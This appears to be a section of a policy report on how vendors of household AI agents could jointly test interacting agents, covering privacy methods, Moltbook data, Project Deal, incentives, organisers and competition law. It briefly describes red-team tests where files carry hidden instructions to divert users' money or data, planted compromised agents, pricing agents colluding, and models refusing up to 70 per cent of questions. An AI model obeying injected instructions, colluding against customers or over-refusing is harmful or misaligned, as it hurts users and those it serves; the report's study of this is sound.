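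Incident counts are misleading unless you know what share of its failures each vendor detects. Suppose vendor A reports 12 wrongly cancelled contracts among its 500 agents, and vendor B reports 3 among its 300. A's reported rate is 2.4 per cent and B's is 1 per cent. But if A detects half of its failures and B only a tenth, the true numbers are 24 and 30. The true rates are then 4.8 and 10 per cent, so B's agents fail about twice as often as A's.

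Failures that arise between agents are the hardest to capture this way. When 640 households switch at once, each vendor's log shows only agents that found a cheaper tariff and took it, as their owners wanted. The retailer that runs short of power can report the shortage but may not know that agents caused it. Schmidt Sciences is asking for infrastructure that would track incidents across whole populations of agents. Stein may be right that large-scale harms from interacting agents are mostly theoretical so far, but small ones would be easy to miss while vendors keep separate records.

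To be useful for a simulation, a report should include the agents' versions, the messages they exchanged and the number of similar interactions that went well, which is needed to estimate the failure rate. Three failures in 300 interactions would matter to the retailer right away, but three in 3 million might never affect it.

### What Moltbook's public records reveal and hide

Interaction records contain ordinary behaviour as well as failures. Moltbook, the social network for agents, provides these records on a scale that no laboratory has matched. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) covers 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments by 183,565 accounts in the six months after the site's launch in January 2026. It compares Moltbook with Reddit in 2008, when Reddit was about as developed. Most comments by Moltbook's agents got no answer,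 while people on Reddit were much more likely to reply to one another. A simulation of Moltbook in which agents held long conversations would therefore be unrealistic, even if each message sounded natural.

The records show who replied to whom, when, and in what words. They generally don't show the models, instructions, memories or tools behind the accounts, as Di Ciocco and colleagues acknowledge. A tester could fit a proxy to an account's posts but not predict how the account's behavior would change if its owner chose another model.

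Even the public part of the record depends on who collects it. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) describes an open dataset with 2.6 million posts and 1.2 million comments up to mid-April, or about 0.5 comments per post. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) reports Moltbook's own totals from around the same time, which were 2.4 million posts and 14.3 million comments, or about six per post. The archive probably missed most of the comments. A tester who used it to estimate comments per post would get a figure too low by a factor of about 13, and would badly underestimate the feedback between agents.

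The number of participants is also unclear. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Moltbook claimed more than 1.6 million registered agents in early February. Gal Nagli, a researcher at the security company Wiz, said he had told his own agent to register a million accounts. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the count of about 17,000 owners, mentioned earlier, came from a private database that Moltbook had accidentally left open. No one could have worked out that count from the posts.

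A tester could therefore put the population at 1.6 million registered agents, about 184,000 accounts active at some point in six months, or 17,000 owners. The number of owners may be the best guide to how many independent decisions the agents represent, because one person's agents may share a model and instructions. A few accounts can also dominate activity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that four accounts wrote 32 per cent of all comments in the first two weeks.

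Some of the accounts may not have been acting autonomously, since people could write posts themselves or tell their agents what to write. Li tried to identify human influence from the timing of posts. Many Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, which activates them at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more, while a person may prompt an agent at any time. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours give about 0.2, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give about 1.3. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people. By this measure, 15 per cent were autonomous, 55 per cent were influenced by people, and the rest were unclear.

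A two-day shutdown offered a partial check, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it ended, 88 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 37 per cent overall. This supports a link between irregular timing and attentive owners, but not the exact percentages. An autonomous agent that responds to news would also post irregularly, and a person could schedule their own writing every four hours. Li could classify only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts, because the others had posted fewer than five times. Li also found no significant link between an account's timing and signs of human involvement in its text. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) is more cautious, arguing that public traces alone cannot establish how much the agents did on their own.

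Moltbook's records are still useful for studying how messages and attacks spread among many unrelated agents. They are less useful for predicting purchases, because an agent's owner loses almost nothing when the agent posts something silly. Researchers could still collect posts at the end of July, but future access is uncertain because Meta announced in March that it was buying the site (Fortune, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook*, 2026).

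### Real users in Project Deal

What users want is the most private input to a simulation and the hardest to invent. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market in which 69 Anthropic employees volunteered this information. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about which belongings they would sell, what they would like to buy, their prices and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Anthropic put each person's answers into their agent's instructions and gave everyone a $100 budget. The agents then listed items, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system for a week without consulting the employees.

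Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same employees and goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. One of the all-Opus runs was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods. They did not learn which run was real until they had filled in a survey about all four.

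Because the people stayed the same, Anthropic could isolate the effect of the model. In the mixed runs, someone with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than someone with a Haiku agent. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the average price was about $20. A multi-vendor test could copy this design by running the same volunteers' instructions through each vendor's agent in turn.

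Real users can also rate their results. They rated deals by Opus and Haiku agents as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. If households also can't tell which agents serve them badly, their complaints would be a poor way to find out.

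One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. A simulation would have counted this as a success because the agent had correctly inferred his taste. Simulated customers own only what the tester specifies, and the tester might not have included a snowboard.

Telling agents to bargain hard turned out to matter little. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from their higher asking prices. After Anthropic adjusted for those prices, hard bargaining had no statistically significant effect. Buyers who asked for it did not pay less. With 69 people, a modest effect could have gone undetected, and Anthropic mentions other research in which people's instructions did affect how well their agents performed. Still, if testers can get only one thing from real users, price limits look more useful than bargaining style.

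The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, all the agents came from one vendor, and nobody had much reason to cheat. A market of strangers using rival vendors' agents could turn out very differently. But the method is affordable. Giving 1,000 volunteer households a budget of $100 each would cost $100,000, some of which they would spend on things they wanted anyway. Volunteers would probably be more interested in technology than the average household, so the tester would have to recruit carefully or give underrepresented households more weight.

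### Differential privacy and rare patterns

Most users will not volunteer, so vendors need ways to publish facts about them as a group without exposing anyone. Removing names is often not enough. A neighbour who knows that a family charges two electric cars and switched retailer on Tuesday may be able to identify the family's record from those two facts.

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single household from a published result. The vendor adds random noise, so that the result would be nearly as likely if any one household were missing from the data. For every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ by one household, and every set of possible results R,

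P(result from D is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in R)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 1, including a household can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely.

One household can change a simple count by at most 1, so the vendor can meet the definition by adding noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε. If ε is 1, the noise exceeds t in either direction with probability e^(−t). Vendor A could then publish its count of 150 switchers with a 95 per cent chance of being off by no more than 3, an error that would make little difference to the retailer.

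Rare events are harder to publish. In the earlier example, vendor B's agent occasionally cancels a contract before it has found a replacement. This fault would occur three or four times an hour among vendor B's 300 households. Many systems suppress small groups, much as Clio does. If vendor B withholds every count below 20, the published data will omit a fault that occurred three times and left three families without a contract.

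With noise but no cut-off, the 3 would usually become a number between 0 and 6. That might justify a closer look, but not if the vendor publishes counts for many patterns, because among 1,000 patterns that never occurred, about 25 would get a noisy count of 3 or more. A cut-off also protects people when analysts discover patterns by searching the data, since a heading such as "families moving to a women's refuge" can expose someone even if the number beside it is wrong.

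Vendor B could instead describe the fault without mentioning the families. "The agent sometimes cancels before it has a new contract" is a fact about the software, and B can confirm it by replaying the decision with invented data. B's reluctance to publish it would then be commercial, which differential privacy for households doesn't address. To hide whether all 300 of its households were in the data, B would need to add noise with a scale of 300, which would make its counts useless.

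Answering repeated questions also weakens the protection. Suppose vendor A publishes how many agents asked for a quote in each of 12 rounds. A household can appear in every count, so if each count has an ε of 1, the total is 12. To keep the total at 1, A has to add noise of scale 12 to each count, which gives an error of up to 36 in 95 per cent of cases. A single total for the hour would be much more accurate, but the tester would lose the timing needed to tell whether agents are following one another.

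### Connecting records from several vendors

Suppose a false rumour that a retailer is about to fail passes from one of vendor A's agents to one of B's and then to one of C's. Vendor A's published records might show that its agent 17 sent a message to an outside agent, and vendor B's might show that its agent 5F received a message and sent another. Each vendor has replaced the real identities with its own codes, so nobody can tell that these records belong to the same chain. Only the links between vendors are missing, but these are most of the links if households meet at random.

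Exact times or prices would let a tester match many of the records, but they would also let a retailer recognise its own customers. Vendors that take anonymity seriously therefore each round or remove exact times and prices, which makes it harder for the tester to see the system as a whole.

With joint computation, vendors can calculate a result from their combined data without showing each other their own data. In the example below, vendors A, B and C have 150, 90 and 60 switchers. Each splits its number into three parts, two of them random, then keeps one part and gives one to each of the other vendors. The vendors use only the last three digits of any sum.

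| | Part for A | Part for B | Part for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A splits 150 | 412 | 305 | 433 |
| Vendor B splits 90 | 870 | 055 | 165 |
| Vendor C splits 60 | 221 | 640 | 199 |
| Total of the column | 503 | 000 | 797 |

Each vendor publishes the total of its own column, and 503 + 0 + 797 = 1300, which becomes 300 after dropping the first digit. Vendor A can work out that the others had 150 between them, but not how many each had. If only two vendors took part, each could work out the other's number from the total, so joint computation sometimes needs added noise as well. The same method would help with rare faults. If the cut-off for reporting were 20 and the three vendors each saw a dangerous pattern seven times, each would suppress it, but their joint count of 21 would pass.

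Tracing the rumour would require both sides of every conversation to log a shared random code. The vendors could then use private set intersection, which ARIA's proposed challenge calls for, to find the codes they have in common, and could count how many chains of messages ended in a switch. They would have to agree on the question in advance, because no one could browse the combined data for surprises. The calculation also would not reveal whether a vendor had entered false records.

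Banks have tried something similar. In 2025, Swift, whose network carries payment messages between banks, announced that it had worked with 13 banks to test ways of detecting fraud. In one experiment, a shared model learned from each bank's data without the data leaving the bank, and it was twice as effective at spotting known frauds as a model trained on one bank's data. In another, banks checked information about suspicious accounts with one another while protecting customers' details. The shared model learned from 10 million artificial transactions, so the result is weak evidence of how much real fraud it would catch, but it shows that competitors can set up such a system.

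Agent vendors would start with less in common than banks, which already use the same account numbers and message formats and lose money to the same criminals. Few agents have even a stable public identifier, so vendors would have to agree on shared codes before they could connect their data.

### Access under the EU's Digital Services Act

All the methods so far depend on vendors choosing to cooperate. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to data from online platforms and search engines that more than 45 million people in the EU use each month. One part of the article covers data already public on a platform. Another part, the Weizenbaum Institute explains, covers private data, such as a user's history of recommendations or a company's internal documents.

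According to *Regulating pressing systemic risks*, researchers apply for private data through a national regulator, which checks the request and passes it to the company. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure. The company can ask the regulator to change the request if it would expose trade secrets or weaken security. Vendors would probably raise that objection to any request for their scaffolds or bargaining rules.

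The EU's Digital Services Act already applied to chatbots built into the platforms and search engines it covers, such as Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. In August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT itself as a very large search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, calls this label odd and explains that the law has no category for AI platforms. It is therefore uncertain whether a data request could cover purchases by ChatGPT's agent as well as searches.

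The record is short and mixed. Researchers who asked for public data in the first year met inconsistent forms, delays and poor-quality data, according to the Weizenbaum Institute. The route to private data opened later, and MLex's *Researchers' data access discussed with big tech at European Commission meeting* (2026) reports that 49 researchers had used it by May 2026, mostly to study illegal content, advertising and the risks of AI. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) describes a meeting with the platforms that month to help get the first requests under way. Goanta and Iamnitchi, whose request failed, described their experience in *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) to help later applicants.

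Article 40 would not help the electricity retailer directly, because the retailer has a commercial interest. An academic could apply, but only to study what the law calls systemic risks, such as threats to elections, fundamental rights or the protection of minors. Many households switching electricity retailers at once would not clearly count as one, although the law mentions consumer protection.

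The threshold is a bigger obstacle because it is based on the number of people. A network with a billion agents and 17,000 owners would fall far below it, and so would a vendor that supplied half the household agents in a small country. Even if several companies were large enough, each would provide only its own data, so researchers would still need common codes, or permission to combine the raw records in a secure place, to find out whose agents had dealt with whose.

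## Who would organise joint testing and why companies would take part

Testers can build stand-ins on their own, but only vendors can supply real agents, private logs and users' instructions. Since the law gives outsiders little access to these, joint testing depends mostly on whether vendors want to take part. They may refuse even if all of them would be better off testing together.

### Why each vendor would rather let the others pay

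Suppose five vendors have equal shares of a market. A joint test costs each participant 4 in engineers' time, computing and legal fees. Each participant creates benefits worth 10, because the test finds faults that would have put customers off agents in general. The five vendors share these benefits equally whether or not they take part, so each participant adds 2 to every vendor's benefits, including its own.

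If all five vendors take part, each receives 10 and pays 4, for a net gain of 6. A vendor that drops out pays nothing and loses only the 2 that came from its own participation, so its net gain rises to 8.

| Other vendors taking part | Gain from joining | Gain from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 |

A vendor is always better off by 2 if it stays out, so if each vendor considers only its own interests, there will be no test and no one will gain. In practice the first vendor to join would do even worse than in the table, because its agents would have no other vendor's agents to interact with.

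A grant of more than 2 to each participant would make joining worthwhile. Alternatively, the vendors could sign a contract that takes effect only if all five sign. A vendor that refused would then prevent the test and gain 0, compared with 6 if all five signed. But that contract gives every vendor a veto, including one with something to hide. If four signatures were enough, each vendor would hope the other four signed so that it didn't have to.

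Participants could also keep some of the results to themselves. If outsiders received only half the benefit, then once three vendors had joined, a fourth would gain more by joining (4) than by staying out (3). But outsiders' agents would keep faults that the participants already knew about, which would harm households.

### Weaknesses, strategies and liability

The cost of 4 leaves out the risk that the test exposes a fault in a vendor's product. If there is a 10 per cent chance of this, and the fault would cost the vendor 30 in lost customers and legal claims, the expected cost rises by 3, to 7. If all five vendors take part, each still gains 3, but each would now be better off by 5 if it stayed out, so a grant would have to exceed 5 to persuade it to take part.

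Vendors also worry about revealing their strategies. For example, rivals could learn from transcripts how an agent makes its last concession. Liability is another worry, because a test report can show that a vendor knew about a fault before it harmed anyone. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against testing.

Responsibility is especially unclear when every agent works as intended and the harm comes from the combination. If 640 households switch at once and the retailer runs short of power, each vendor can blame the others. Reid and colleagues suggest that companies agree in advance how to settle such disputes, and that each sign a record of what its own agents did. Signing stops a company from changing its account later, though it does not prove the record is true.

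Companies can profit from some of the failures they would have to report. When pricing agents settle on high prices without being told to collude, sellers gain at their customers' expense. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and co-authors, which found that margins rose by about 36 per cent in markets with two or three competitors after those competitors adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms were not language models, but electricity retailers whose agents behaved similarly would have little reason to volunteer for a collusion test.

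### Four kinds of organiser

Joint testing needs an organiser with access to the agents, enough neutrality for rivals to trust it, and some way of dealing with vendors that refuse to take part, but none of the likely candidates has all three.

| Organiser | Access to agents | Neutrality | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body | Good for members' agents | Doubtful if large members pay for it and write the tests | Over members only, and they can leave |
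| Platform owner | Sees what agents do on its platform, but not how they work | Doubtful if it sells agents too | Can refuse entry to the platform |
| Public agency | Depends on the law or on vendors' goodwill | Usually good, though it may favour domestic companies | Strong if a law provides it |
| Independent laboratory | Products on sale, and whatever vendors lend | Good if vendors don't control its funding | None |

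A comparison site is well placed to organise a test of household agents, because agents that want to reach its retailers have to accept its terms. In the invented case, a vendor would take part if access to the site were worth more than 2 to it, or more than 5 once its fears are included. But vendors may move to a rival site that requires no test. A site with its own shopping agent could also design the test to favour that agent.

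Public agencies often have less power to compel companies to take part than their status suggests. Even the Bank of England relied on voluntary participation for its private markets exercise, and ARIA cannot make any company enter the Scaling Trust Arena.

Dividing the work among several organisations can make up for some of these weaknesses. ARIA planned to choose the Arena's challenges, pay a partner to build and run them, and get independent opinions from a safety committee on matters such as changing the rules and disclosing faults. For the electricity market, the comparison site could require the test, an independent laboratory could run it, and the regulator could see the full results. Each vendor would receive only its own logs and the market totals.

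### Rivals testing each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public API and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic's tests included checks for flattery, self-preservation and help with misuse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

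Each company found weaknesses in the other's models. On OpenAI's tests for invented facts, for example, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, which avoided many errors but made them less useful. OpenAI's models refused less often but made more errors when they could not browse the web.

The comparison was not entirely even because one set of tests reused conversations in which people had tried to manipulate particular OpenAI models. The same wording might not expose a Claude model's weaknesses, so a good score on those tests could overstate Claude's resistance to manipulation. OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions and said that common testing software would make future exchanges easier.

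Two companies that test each other's models largely avoid free-riding, because each can withhold its own work if the other does nothing. This arrangement is harder to extend to a whole market, since five vendors would need ten exchanges and 20 would need 190. Even then, each test would cover only one company's models. The exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic shows that rivals can cooperate on safety testing, but it provides no evidence of how their agents would interact, because the companies did not run their models together.

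### Joint exercises by national institutes

Governments have also tested agents jointly. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK, together with the European Commission. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists two earlier joint exercises, in November 2024 and February 2025.

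In the fraud and leakage tests, each agent received a task and a set of simulated tools. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but involved a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money or data to someone else. In a third group, the agent could cause harm through an oversight, such as posting a batch of tweets without noticing that one contained a password. Two models acted as the agents, in nine languages, and two others judged the results before people checked them.

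Seah and colleagues were more interested in how to test agents than in the scores. They had to adapt some tasks from tests of chatbots, because few public tests of agents existed. Some of the original tests used a language model to imitate the tools, so the same action could produce different responses. The institutes wrote fixed tools to replace the model. The organisers of a joint test of household agents would face the same choice between a flexible simulated market and a repeatable one.

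The institutes did not test interaction, because the two agents were never run together. Their exercise is still a useful model for organising tests of interaction, since it divided the work among countries and produced a common method. The same institutes could agree on a shared environment for agents from several vendors, but the United States, where many of the leading vendors are based, is not listed as a participant.

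### A $10 million fund that puts testbeds first

In June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google.org announced a joint fund of up to $10 million for research on interacting agents (Google DeepMind, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). Schmidt Sciences puts testbeds first in its research agenda because researchers working on the other topics (agent networks, infrastructure and oversight) need somewhere to compare results. It is asking for environments in which many agents, built on leading models, can interact over long periods with realistic tools, memories and budgets.

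Applicants must consider whether commercial interests would solve the problem anyway. According to Schmidt Sciences, reviewers look for a "clear market, coordination, or incentive failure", and the five vendors in the example face one. Grants last one to two years and are either up to $300,000 or between $300,000 and $1 million. The fund could pay for ten of the largest projects. ARIA set aside about £10 million for the Arena alone, so the fund is better suited to starting several testbeds than to running a large one for years.

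Companies can join a project as partners but cannot lead one. This should help keep the research independent, although Google DeepMind is both a funder and a vendor, and each funder may add conditions to the projects it supports. Grants can cover the organiser's costs and some of the participants', but a vendor that fears exposing a fault may still decline to take part.

### Service terms and the right to test

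An independent laboratory can test many products without their vendors taking part, but it still has to accept the terms of service, and the limits these set can be uncertain. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, accusing it of breaking terms that banned reverse engineering and the use of the models to develop competing products. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, writing and safety.

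OpenAI defended this as industry-standard benchmarking (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The two companies published their joint tests later the same month, so the dispute didn't end their cooperation on safety. But the same comparison can also help a company find a rival's faults and improve its own product, and a vendor that controls access can decide whether to treat it as safety testing or as competition.

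Proxies are harder to fit into such terms than ordinary tests, because making one involves training software on another company's output. Vendors have good reason to be wary of this. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office cites Anthropic's discovery that Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. A researcher who sends vendor B's agent thousands of automated questions may look much the same to vendor B.

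A special licence could separate the two. Vendor B could let an approved laboratory fit a proxy for use only in simulations, on condition that the laboratory doesn't sell the proxy or use it to serve customers, and deletes it after the test. The licence would also have to allow the laboratory to publish unfavourable results. Otherwise, vendor B could approve the test and then suppress the results.

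### Competition law and safe harbours

Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) limits what rivals can tell one another and agree to do, which complicates any test of a market. To find out whether retailers' agents collude, for example, the organiser needs to know how the agents set prices, but competing retailers should not exchange that information.

Uncertainty about the law can stop a test that a court would have allowed. Just Security reports that companies' lawyers won't let researchers contact rival firms about security work because the law is too unclear, and that the problem may be worse for start-ups that can afford little legal advice. A Lawfare article argues that the mere possibility of enforcement can deter a cautious company.

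In July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed a safe harbour for AI, a rule that would protect specified conduct from legal action. Their *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information, software, data and staff to evaluate or test certain security risks, including help with making weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and AI that evades human control. The companies would have to act in good faith and almost entirely for that purpose, and would have to prove both if sued.

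The bill would do little for the household agents. A rush of customers to one retailer would probably not count as a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, though agents that destabilised the electricity grid might. The bill also excludes exchanges of price or cost information. The organiser could give the agents invented prices, as in the negotiation between 24 and 30 cents, but their bargaining would still reveal something about the companies' strategies. Sending each vendor's logs only to an independent laboratory would reduce this risk.

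The bill also counts systematically querying a model to copy its abilities as unauthorised access if the vendor has not allowed it. It would therefore help companies work together against the kind of copying that Anthropic discovered, but it would not give researchers the right to fit a proxy without the vendor's permission.

Many objections to safe harbours concern agreements to slow AI development rather than joint testing. The bill would also let companies agree to delay or limit development for security reasons if they notified the Justice Department first. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the big AI companies' request for an exemption a ruse. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", meaning that it would protect established companies from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). A lawsuit filed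 in September 2026 accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

A joint test is easier to defend than a joint slowdown, because participants can keep competing and release whatever they like. But it could still shut out small vendors, however safe their agents were, if large vendors designed a test that cost millions to enter and persuaded platforms to require it. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warned of a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

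The Chamber had asked the experts about agreements to slow the release of AI. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the competition agencies would help. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also argues that companies already have several lawful ways to work together on safety. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) wants the agencies to go further and write safe harbours for AI safety work into their general guidelines on collaboration.

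A review letter looks like the better starting point for a joint test. The organiser could describe who would enter, what information each vendor would receive and how small companies could take part, and the Justice Department could object to any detail. A letter would not prevent private lawsuits, but it would answer many of the lawyers' questions without protecting agreements that have nothing to do with testing.

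Joint testing carries liability risks as well as competition-law risks, and these also call for protection. ARIA was open to sharing liability with the Arena's operator, or giving the operator a safe harbour, in case an entrant's malicious code caused harm during an authorised challenge, though it warned that this might not always be possible. Vendors would probably want similar protection for faults they disclose and fix promptly. If that protection also covered faults they left unfixed, households would lose a way to hold them responsible.

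### Making vendors take part

Reid and colleagues propose making joint testing compulsory for companies that bring their agents into a shared environment. The agreement companies sign would include this requirement, and the environment would provide a sandbox, record the interactions and share the results among the participants. In some tests, the organiser would plant a compromised agent to see whether its malicious instructions spread from company to company. Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so they do not propose requiring the tests by law.

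Existing standards cover some of what such an agreement would need. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, covers trusted logs for agents that serve several principals inside one organisation, and Reid and colleagues think the idea could extend across companies. Technical standards for verifying an agent's identity are mature, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. These standards would help an organiser work out who did what in a test, but they do not get vendors to take part. The EU's Digital Services Act can give researchers access to some companies' data, but that is different from making those companies enter their agents in a test.

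The main reason to make joint testing compulsory is that the market can look safer than it is when some vendors stay away. Compulsion also stops vendors from gaining by letting others pay. If all five vendors have to take part, each gains 6 and none can get 8 by dropping out. Compulsion is also probably the only way to test companies that profit from a failure such as collusion.

A reluctant company that was forced to take part could still send an unusually cautious version of its agent, answer questions slowly and share as little as the rules allow. Rules can also lock in a testing method before anyone knows whether it works. The national institutes were still learning how to test single agents, and a law based on their first attempt might have required tools that gave a different response each time. A fixed cost of 4 that a large vendor hardly notices could also ruin a small one. Exempting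 small vendors would help them, but the tests would then miss their agents, and a few unusual agents can be enough to set off a rush.

Voluntary schemes are better for working out the testing method. Companies can try an approach, admit it failed and change it without waiting for a new rule. They may also share more when they know the first results won't lead to a fine. The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic needed no new law and produced unflattering findings about both companies. But it involved only two willing companies, so it is weak evidence that a voluntary scheme could cover a whole market.

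It would be sensible to begin with volunteers, publish the method, and make testing compulsory once different laboratories can repeat the results. A comparison site could then require every vendor to take part, with lower fees for small vendors. The regulator would need to step in only if vendors moved to sites that did not require testing, or if agents dealt directly with retailers, so no site could refuse them entry.

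Even a law would not cover some agents. A household can run an open-source agent such as OpenClaw on its own computer, using a rented model and instructions that the household wrote. No single vendor is responsible for that combination, and the household is unlikely to take part in a joint test. The organiser could pay some of these owners to join and use reference agents in place of the rest.
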